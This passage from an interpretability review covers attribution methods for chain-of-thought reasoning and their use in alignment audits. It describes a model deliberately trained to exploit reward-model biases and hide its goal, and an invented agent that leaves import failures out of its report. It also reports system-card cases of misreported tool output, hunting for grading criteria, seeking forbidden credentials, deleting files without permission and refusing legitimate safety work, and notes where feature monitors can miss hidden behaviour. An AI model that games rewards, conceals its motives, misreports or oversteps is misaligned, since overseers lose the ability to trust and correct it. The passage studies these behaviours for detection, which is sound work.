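| Generated sentence | Sources of its credit |
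|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | "There are 3 boxes of 12 pencils" (1.0) |
| 36 − 4 = 32 | The line above (0.6), "4 pencils are missing" (0.4) |
| The answer is 32 | The line above (0.9), "How many are left?" (0.1) |

Multiplying along the paths gives the boxes 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.54 of the credit for the answer, the missing pencils 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the question 0.1. Direct attribution would have found only the question. For a whole graph, CAGE adds up the paths with the influence formula that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune feature graphs.

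The constraints keep the calculation stable but limit what the graph can show. A sentence that made a later one less likely gets a weight of zero, so the graph doesn't show suppression. And because the weights must sum to 1, all the credit for a generated sentence goes to earlier text, even if the model supplied a fact it learned in training.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. RISE measures faithfulness by removing parts of the prompt in order of their supposed importance and averaging the remaining probability of the original output. A lower score is better, because removing the parts that matter should make the probability fall quickly. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons on RISE and a related measure, MAS, which also checks whether the sizes of the scores match their effects. The average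 improvement was 16% on arithmetic word problems and 11% on the other two datasets, though some individual differences were tiny.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different test. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into the word problems and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and in the best case the average proportion rose from 20% to 46%. However, the test favors methods that spread credit evenly, and a model may actually rely on one relevant sentence more than another.

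They also tried relaxing the constraints and report that this consistently made the results worse, but their results for Qwen3-8B are mixed. Without the sum-to-1 rule, the RISE score worsened from 0.186 to 0.212 with an attribution method based on masking sentences, but improved slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, with one based on attention and gradients.

### FlashTrace: a whole span in one pass

CAGE needs an attribution for every generated sentence, which takes a lot of computation for long outputs, especially at the level of tokens. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, FlashTrace. The usual approach calculates how much each of the N tokens in the context, including earlier output, contributed to each of the M output tokens. This requires on the order of M × N operations. For 5,000 tokens written in response to a 100-token prompt,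 M × N is about 25 million, and each operation involves vectors with thousands of entries. Pan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours for an output of this length.

FlashTrace explains all M tokens together. An attention head turns each source token into a vector and adds that same vector to each later position, scaled by that position's attention weight. If a source has weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 at three output tokens, the software can add them to get 0.6 and multiply the vector once instead of three times. It still has to add up the M × N weights, but adding single numbers takes little computation compared with processing long vectors.

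The importance of a source token in a given layer is then

importance = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

where Y is the sum of the output tokens' vectors, Z is the source's total contribution to them, and ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If Y is (4, 2) and Z is (1, 1), removing Z leaves (3, 1), so the importance is 6 − 4 = 2. FlashTrace normalises these scores and adds them up over all heads and layers. Like most feature graphs, it takes the attention weights as given.

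On its own, this pass gives most of the credit to the reasoning. In a pilot study of one retrieval problem, Pan and colleagues found that as the reasoning got longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the credit for the answer grew from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant prompt tokens that an existing method ranked in its top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. One example can't show how general this pattern is, but we would expect it when each step builds on the one before.

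To pass the credit back, FlashTrace runs again with the reasoning as its target and weights each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first pass. Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning. If the second pass gives 60% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt, the prompt gains 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, for a total of 64%. The other 36% stays on the reasoning, and another pass, or "hop", could trace it further. Pan and colleagues use one hop after the first pass in their main experiments.

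### How well FlashTrace works

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace mainly on Qwen3-8B, with 66 to 100 correctly answered problems per task. Besides needle tasks, they used variable tracking, in which the model follows a value through a chain of assignments such as X1 = 5, X2 = X1. They also used HotpotQA and MorehopQA, which require combining several facts, and MATH, which consists of competition problems. "Evidence found" is the share of relevant prompt tokens that a method ranks in its top 10%.

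| Task | Measure | Best other method | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needles (6 versions) | Evidence found | 8–58% | 8–56% |
| Variable tracking (4 versions) | Evidence found | 17–25% | 51–76% |
| HotpotQA | Evidence found | 34% | 38% |
| HotpotQA | RISE (lower is better) | 0.074 | 0.033 |
| MorehopQA | RISE | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| MATH | RISE | 0.354 | 0.348 |

FlashTrace's clearest advantage was on variable tracking, where the evidence is a chain of separate statements. On the needle tasks and MATH, it did about as well as the best other method. Information Flow Routes (IFR), the strongest competitor, had better MAS results than FlashTrace on 6 of the 11 versions of the needle, variable-tracking and HotpotQA tasks.

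The recursive hop seems to contribute less than one would expect from the design. On MorehopQA, the RISE score was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it, while MAS improved from 0.209 to 0.205. These differences are very small, although Pan and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, and FlashTrace beat IFR even without recursion. One likely reason is that RISE depends only on how the prompt tokens are ranked, so moving credit from the reasoning to the prompt affects the score only if it changes the ranking. The hop may matter more for variable tracking, but Pan and colleagues report this comparison only for MorehopQA.

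With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace was over 130 times faster than IFR. It took under 20 seconds on a machine with five 80-gigabyte processors, while IFR took over 38 minutes. The advantage depends on the length of the output. For HotpotQA problems with 4,096-token prompts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7. Another method, AttnLRP, took 2.6 seconds, but its attributions were much less faithful.

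Most of the prompts in the retrieval tests were only 1,024 tokens long. On HotpotQA, FlashTrace still scored better than IFR at 2,048 tokens (a RISE score of 0.036 against 0.059) and 4,096 tokens (0.025 against 0.040). Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. FlashTrace was about 10% worse on RISE and 6% worse on MAS but took 94% less time.

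The FlashTrace paper recommends treating the results as coarse when the evidence is spread over many tokens, because the method then gives each token only a little credit and may rank important ones too low. It can also give too much credit to formatting and connecting words.

### Replacing or hiding a sentence

FlashTrace's scores measure how much information flows from one token to another, so Pan and colleagues have to check separately that removing the tokens changes the output. Bogdan and colleagues instead test a sentence's effect directly. They cut off a chain of thought just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. If the answers differ a lot, the sentence mattered. Of the continuations that replace the sentence, they count only those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the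 original, since a paraphrase would reveal little.

The model itself writes the replacement, which avoids the corrections that Kang and colleagues saw when they altered written sums by hand.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 10 difficult mathematics problems, one right and one wrong for each problem. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence could require 14,400 continuations for a response of average length, or roughly 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the response.

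Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects on the answer, while calculations mattered less. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gave the opposite ranking, with calculations changing the answer most. The two results are compatible because a plan has no effect if the model must answer before carrying it out, and once the model has a plan, the calculations may follow almost automatically.

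Bogdan and colleagues measured links between individual sentences by masking: they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because masking is meant to capture direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. But with a correlation this low, a sentence can look important by one method and unimportant by the other.

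In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) describe AttriCoT, which takes less computation than resampling. It deletes one unit of text at a time, such as a sentence, and measures how probable the rest of the original text remains. The model doesn't have to generate new text, and each deletion shows the effect on every later unit at once. A prompt and response with 150 units therefore need about 150 passes, whereas resampling requires thousands of continuations.

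AttriCoT then fits a linear model to the log probability of each later unit:

log probability ≈ constant + sum of the importance scores of the earlier units present

If each unit is deleted once and the fit has no penalty on large scores, a unit's importance score is the drop in log probability when it is missing. Unlike CAGE's weights, this score can be negative, which happens when a sentence makes a later one less likely.

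Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with masking and with prompting a language model to judge the links, using four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's largest gains in score were 15% to 30% over masking, depending on the model, and 70% to 165% over the prompted judgements. The score reflects how perturbing the units that a method ranks as important changes the model's behaviour. AttriCoT uses a similar procedure, which may give it an advantage.

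Redundancy can hide which units matter, as it can with suppressed features. If the model writes that there are 36 pencils and repeats this two sentences later, deleting just one of the sentences may have little effect. A second version of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs, but with 150 units it would try only 150 of about 11,000 pairs. A linear model also has no term to represent that either sentence is enough.

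### Reasoning that never became text

When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's hint, the feature graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. A text graph could show that "0.8" depended on the hint, which would be good evidence that the written reasoning was misleading. But the model never wrote down the division, so the text graph would have no node for it.

Unwritten steps can also make the written ones look more important than they are. Suppose a model settles on an answer while processing the sentence "Let me think about this carefully", and later tokens retrieve that answer through attention. Masking the sentence would change the output and so give it a high score, even though its words contribute nothing. Resampling would probably give it a low score, because the model could do the same work while writing a different sentence. A large gap between the two scores might therefore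 indicate hidden computation, but the two methods' scores differ so often that the gap alone would be weak evidence.

Wei and colleagues explicitly leave the model's internal reasoning out of their analysis. Pan and colleagues suggest, but do not test, using FlashTrace to find the parts of the input that matter and then studying the features there. This could greatly reduce the number of feature graphs that researchers have to read. However, the combined method would miss a hidden step if FlashTrace gave too little credit to the tokens where that step took place.

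## Auditing: a test model with a hidden goal and the long runs of agents

An alignment audit checks whether a model that seems to behave well is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Tracing an answer back to earlier sentences may not reveal such a goal, because the model may never write it down. Attribution graphs might reveal it because they represent the model's internal computation. Researchers have tried them on a model that they deliberately gave a hidden goal.

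### A model trained to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a weakness in how developers usually train chat models. People can't rate every answer, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings, and then train the chat model to get high scores from it. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model that had information about those mistakes could learn to exploit them instead of helping the user.

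Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and give low scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers continued the model's pretraining on synthetic articles, memos and chat logs that treated these biases as real findings, often citing a fictional Oxford study. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. They also trained it to keep its motives secret, partly using prompts designed to make it confess.

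The model also exploited the five held-back biases and new ones described in its prompt. A version trained without the synthetic documents did this much less. The model had therefore learned something closer to a general rule of doing whatever reward models rate highly than to a list of 47 habits.

### What the graphs showed

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. The transcoder's training text included the fictional documents but no dialogues. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only on passages about the Oxford study or the biases.

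They then tried 100 short questions and statements in the Human/Assistant chat format, and the feature was active in all 100. Without the format, it was active in only one, a request related to one of the biases, for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features that seemed connected with the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues, but in at most 3% of the same texts without the format. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the Assistant character.

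They built graphs for three of the model's odd behaviours. When asked for a poem, the model often added a verse about the poem itself. After listing law schools, it told the user to call 911 if they saw a crime, or reminded them to vote. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In each graph, the bias features contributed to the behaviour, and suppressing them changed the output.

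| Behaviour | Normally | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Reminder to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the first two graphs, features for the chat format activated the bias features, which combined with features for poetry or law to produce the odd addition. The researchers had never trained the model to add the verse or mention 911, so these results support the idea that the model has a general goal.

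In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the bias features had only a weak effect. Most of the support for "Chocolate" came from features for things like herbs, which now promoted the word directly. The model had been trained on this bias, and the behaviour seems to have become partly automatic. The model's answers alone would not have revealed this difference.

Lindsey and colleagues had advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew about the hidden goal and the list of biases, so they could trace the token where a known symptom began. Their transcoder was also trained on documents describing the biases, which probably helped it form a clear feature for the biases and certainly made that feature easier to label. There might be no such documents for a goal that a model picked up by accident.

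They were surprised, however, that the bias features were active in every dialogue. They suggest looking for a model's most ingrained traits among the features tied to the chat format. This requires only a count of how often each feature is active, not a graph. Marks and colleagues counted this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active on more than 90% of the tokens that introduce the Assistant's reply, and two of them concerned reward-model biases. A person could look through 83 features in an afternoon, but Marks and colleagues thought of the method only after noticing one of these features.

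### The blind auditing exercise

Marks and colleagues also gave the model to four teams that knew nothing about its goal or training. The teams had about three days to look for anything concerning and then explain one specific behaviour, the verse about the poem. To succeed, a team had to name reward-model biases as the cause and list more than 90% of them.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample (0.01%) were synthetic documents about the biases. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

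| Team | Access | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data, SAEs allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data, SAEs allowed | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Failed after 14+ | 70+ |

The first three teams all found the synthetic documents, and the rest of the audit was then easy. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each odd behaviour directly.

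The teams' times are a poor guide to which method works best. Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team, and Marks and colleagues split it after one member found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. Team 1's time therefore reflects one unusually fast person. Team 3 reached the documents partly by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to appear in two places, which is unlikely to help in a real audit.

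Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were most active on the full stop. One of them led to the documents, but the researcher went through almost 200 features before finding it. According to Marks and colleagues, the search would have taken much less time on the word "behaviors", so the choice of token made a large difference even in an 11-word sentence.

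Marks and colleagues later found that ordinary search software could have replaced this step. Given the same sentence as a query, a small open model that ranks texts by similarity of meaning put a synthetic document in 20th place. This search never uses the audited model, so Team 1's success is weak evidence that auditors need to look inside a model. The SAE did better in other tests, where the researchers gave the model examples of its strange behaviour. It revealed bias features, while the search usually failed.

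None of the teams used attribution graphs, so the exercise doesn't test whether graphs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic researchers later replicated the hidden-goal model and found a relevant feature, but they did not run an auditing game and write that they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team. Marks and colleagues write that their exercise may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the training data, which stated the crucial facts outright.

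### How much it means to find nothing

Lindsey and colleagues consider what an audit with attribution graphs would contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They think that finding no sign of a hidden goal in a new model would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the problem.

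The size of the update depends on how often the method would catch a real problem. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous before the audit, d is the chance that the audit detects a real danger, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

probability of danger after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 10% and d at 25%, the probability falls from 10% to 7.7%. With d at 90%, it falls to 1.1%.

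Nobody has measured d for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, but that fraction doesn't measure d, because a graph can explain much of an answer and still omit a hidden motive. Their study of the hidden-goal model doesn't measure d either, since they knew about the goal beforehand. To estimate d, researchers would have to run blind audits on many models, some with hidden goals and some without.

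### The number of graphs in an agent's run

The test model's hidden goal showed up in short conversations. But developers increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, call tools such as a search engine or a command line, and read the results before deciding what to do next. In a single run, the model can write thousands of tokens and read many more.

Lindsey and colleagues report that when a graph works well, a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. At ten minutes per graph, reading one graph for each of 5,000 output tokens would take about 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks of 40 hours. At 90 minutes per graph, the middle of their estimate for a fuller reading, it would take 7,500 hours.

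| Tokens traced in the run | Graphs | At 10 minutes each | At 90 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output token | 5,000 | 833 hours | 7,500 hours |
| One per 25-token sentence | 200 | 33 hours | 300 hours |
| One for each of 40 tool calls | 40 | 7 hours | 60 hours |
| One chosen decision | 1 | 10 minutes | 1.5 hours |

An auditor could do the work in the last two rows, but would have to assume that the important computation happens at the chosen tokens. This assumption could fail, because an agent might decide to hide something while writing an unremarkable sentence between two tool calls.

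Text the agent reads doesn't need separate graphs, but it makes every later graph larger. If the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000, a graph near the end of the run would have about 5.5 million active features, and a cap of 5,000 nodes would cover less than 0.1% of them.

### A constructed audit of one omission

An auditor with a specific question can do much better than this. The following example is constructed, and all its numbers are invented.

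A company asks an agent to import 240 customer records into a database and write a short report. During a run of 20,000 tokens, a tool returns an error listing three records that failed. The agent carries on. Its report begins "The import finished successfully" and never mentions the failures, and the auditor wants to know why.

To choose the token, the auditor cuts the run off at several points and has the model continue 100 times from each, much as Bogdan and colleagues did with sentences in a chain of thought.

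| Run continued from | Reports that mention the failures |
|---|---|
| Just after the error message | 48 of 100 |
| Just before the report | 45 of 100 |
| After "The import finished" | 42 of 100 |
| After "The import finished successfully" | 8 of 100 |

The large drop comes at "successfully", so the auditor decides to trace that word. The smaller differences could easily be chance, since the standard error of each count is about five.

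This choice can mislead, because about half of the reports omit the failures even when the model continues from just after the error message. Part of the cause must come earlier, perhaps from the company's instructions or the model's training. If the chance of mentioning the failures had fallen gradually over 1,000 tokens, no single token would have stood out.

The model gave "successfully" a probability of 60% and the alternative "with", as in "finished with three errors", 15%. The auditor uses the difference between their logits as a contrastive target. This difference is the natural logarithm of 60/15, or about 1.4.

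But "with" could also lead to "with no problems", so the auditor has to insert the word into the report and check that the model goes on to mention the failures. The explanation also depends on which alternative the auditor chooses. Explaining why the agent did not stop and consult the user when it saw the error requires a graph at a much earlier token.

At 100 active features per token, the full run has about 2 million in total. The auditor cuts it to 300 tokens containing the task, the error message and the start of the report, which leaves about 30,000 active features. Sentence-level attribution could help decide which passages to keep. In the short version, the model gives "successfully" a probability of 57% and "with" 14%, so it still seems to show the behaviour.

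However, the short version can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. The attention heads may barely draw on the error message in the full run, where it is thousands of tokens back, but draw on it heavily in the short version, where something else favours a positive report. The auditor can check for this by deleting the error message from both versions. If that lowers the probability of "with" only in the short one, the two versions work differently, and a graph of the short one would not explain the behaviour in the full run.

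Suppose the graph shows "task completed" features promoting "successfully" and weaker "error" features supporting "with". This explanation looks complete even if a feature for "problem the user should know about" stayed off, because inactive features have no nodes. To find such a feature, the auditor needs a comparison, such as a run in which 200 records failed and the agent reported the failures. A feature active only in that run is a candidate to add to the graph by hand.

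Lindsey and colleagues studied a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a dangerous request and declined only in its second sentence. They compared it with a plainly worded request that the model refused at once. The graphs suggested that in the first case the model had initially recognized the dangerous topic but not what the user wanted done. When the researchers strongly activated a feature for the specific request, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the general topic raised the probability of an immediate refusal to no more than 6%. The successful intervention also required letting the attention patterns change.

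The auditor ablates the "task completed" features by setting them to zero, first in the short version and then in the original run. If the probability of "with" in the original run rises from 15% to 40%, the features contributed to the agent's choice of words. But they may promote the word "successfully" in any report. To check, the auditor repeats the ablation on a run in which all 240 records were imported. If the probability of "with" rises by as much there, the features don't explain why the agent left out an error.

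If intervening on the features changes nothing, they may still be relevant, since other features may do the same job. The direction of an effect can also be hard to interpret. When Marks and colleagues steered the hidden-goal model, some bias features had strong negative effects on behaviours they should have promoted, and the researchers do not yet understand why.

If every step goes well, the auditor has an explanation for one word in one report. That explanation would not show whether the agent usually leaves out errors. The auditor could find that out with less work by running the agent on many similar tasks.

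### What developers have used on agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, contains a real case that resembles the constructed one. In an automated test of the model's behaviour, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

Researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model had intended to deceive the user. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from that computation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result when the model wrote its answer.

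Features for deception and false information did become active after the model had written 491. Anthropic concludes that the model inserted the number without intending to deceive but then registered that its report was misleading. The graph helped because it separated the causes of the answer from what followed it, which a list of active features could not do.

The case suited the method well because the behavioural test had already found the problem, the misreport was a single number, and the tool's result provided the alternative number. Anthropic published the graph only as a simplified diagram and did not report an ablation to test it.

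For other questions about Opus 4.6, Anthropic used methods that are easier to apply to long texts. One is the activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to put the internal activity on a single token into words. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Researchers ran the oracle on every token of five such conversations and searched its descriptions for the names of languages. Software could do this search, so nobody had to read a graph for each token. They found that the model had represented the user's supposed native language long before it replied.

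They also examined why the model refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. In one example, features for harmful requests were active on the user's message before the model began to reply, which suggests that it refused because it had classified the request as harmful. Researchers had suspected that one of its stated reasons was a false excuse, but they found no new features for concealment where it gave that reason. This second finding is weaker evidence because an SAE may lack a feature for that kind of concealment.

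Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview listed SAE features, steering and several other recurring methods for studying the model's internals, but not attribution graphs. The researchers sometimes calculated which features affected an output, but did not trace the connections between features.

They also monitored features at scale during training. They chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and recorded each feature's highest value in each sampled transcript. The software flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Other Claude models then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

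In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the task's grading criteria. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so. It emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. This kind of monitoring can point a researcher to an interesting moment in a very long run, but it doesn't explain what caused the model's action.

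To study what causes the model to take destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files, Anthropic collected transcripts in which it had done so. Researchers cut each transcript off just before the action, let the model continue many times, and steered various features to see whether the action became more or less likely. This method resembles the first and last steps of the constructed audit, but it doesn't use a graph between them.

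Steering tests can be hard to interpret. In one case, the model searched for login credentials that it was not supposed to use. Both lowering and raising a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made this search less common. Lowering the feature led the model to do the task by ordinary means, while raising it often led the model to call the task unsafe and refuse. A researcher who had only raised the feature might have concluded that it prevents risky behaviour.

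Anthropic also describes several limits. The method that puts activity into words, which the company now calls an activation verbalizer, may produce false details, so the researchers rely mainly on themes that recur over several tokens. They had difficulty linking changes in behaviour during training to particular internal features. They also did much of this work on early versions of Mythos Preview, which may not represent the final version.

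Isolated cases of deception by omission also came up in real tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic investigated them by monitoring features and by sampling text from characters other than the Assistant. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, OpenAI) describes using SAE features to study the mechanisms behind a model's misaligned outputs.

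No published audit appears to trace an agent's whole run with attribution graphs. The Opus 4.6 case covers one number, and the methods developers have applied to whole transcripts do not show how one feature leads to another.

When there are many agents, investigators mostly read what the agents wrote. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators relied on those messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Reading a graph for every token would take over a million hours, even if each transcript had only 5,000 output tokens.

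### Who chooses the moment?

Supporters of attribution graphs can reply that auditors don't need a graph for every token, and should use graphs at a few chosen moments to find explanations that nobody had thought of. Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that simpler tools may be enough to test it. The tool-result case supports this use of graphs, since the active features had suggested deception and the graph suggested a different cause.

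Critics can object that choosing which moments to trace is the hard part. In the hidden-goal study, the researchers knew which behaviours to trace because they had the list of biases. With Opus 4.6, a behavioural test had already found the false report. A well-hidden omission might leave nothing odd in the transcript, and then the auditor would have no reason to build a graph at the right token.

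Feature monitoring could help choose which moments to analyze, but it detects only concepts that researchers have listed in advance, and only when their values are unusually high. The main bias feature in the hidden-goal model was active in every dialogue. If the reference set had come from the same model, that activity would have looked normal, and a top-1% threshold might never have singled out the transcripts that mattered. A high threshold would also miss an omission that happened because a feature stayed off.

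The published cases support using attribution graphs to examine a moment that something else has flagged, but they provide almost no evidence about audits in which nothing has been flagged. Researchers could test whether graphs help in such audits by repeating the blind exercise with long agent runs, some of which contain a planted omission. All teams would get the transcripts and feature monitoring, but only some would get graphs. If the teams with graphs found no more omissions than the others, the critics' objection would look much stronger.
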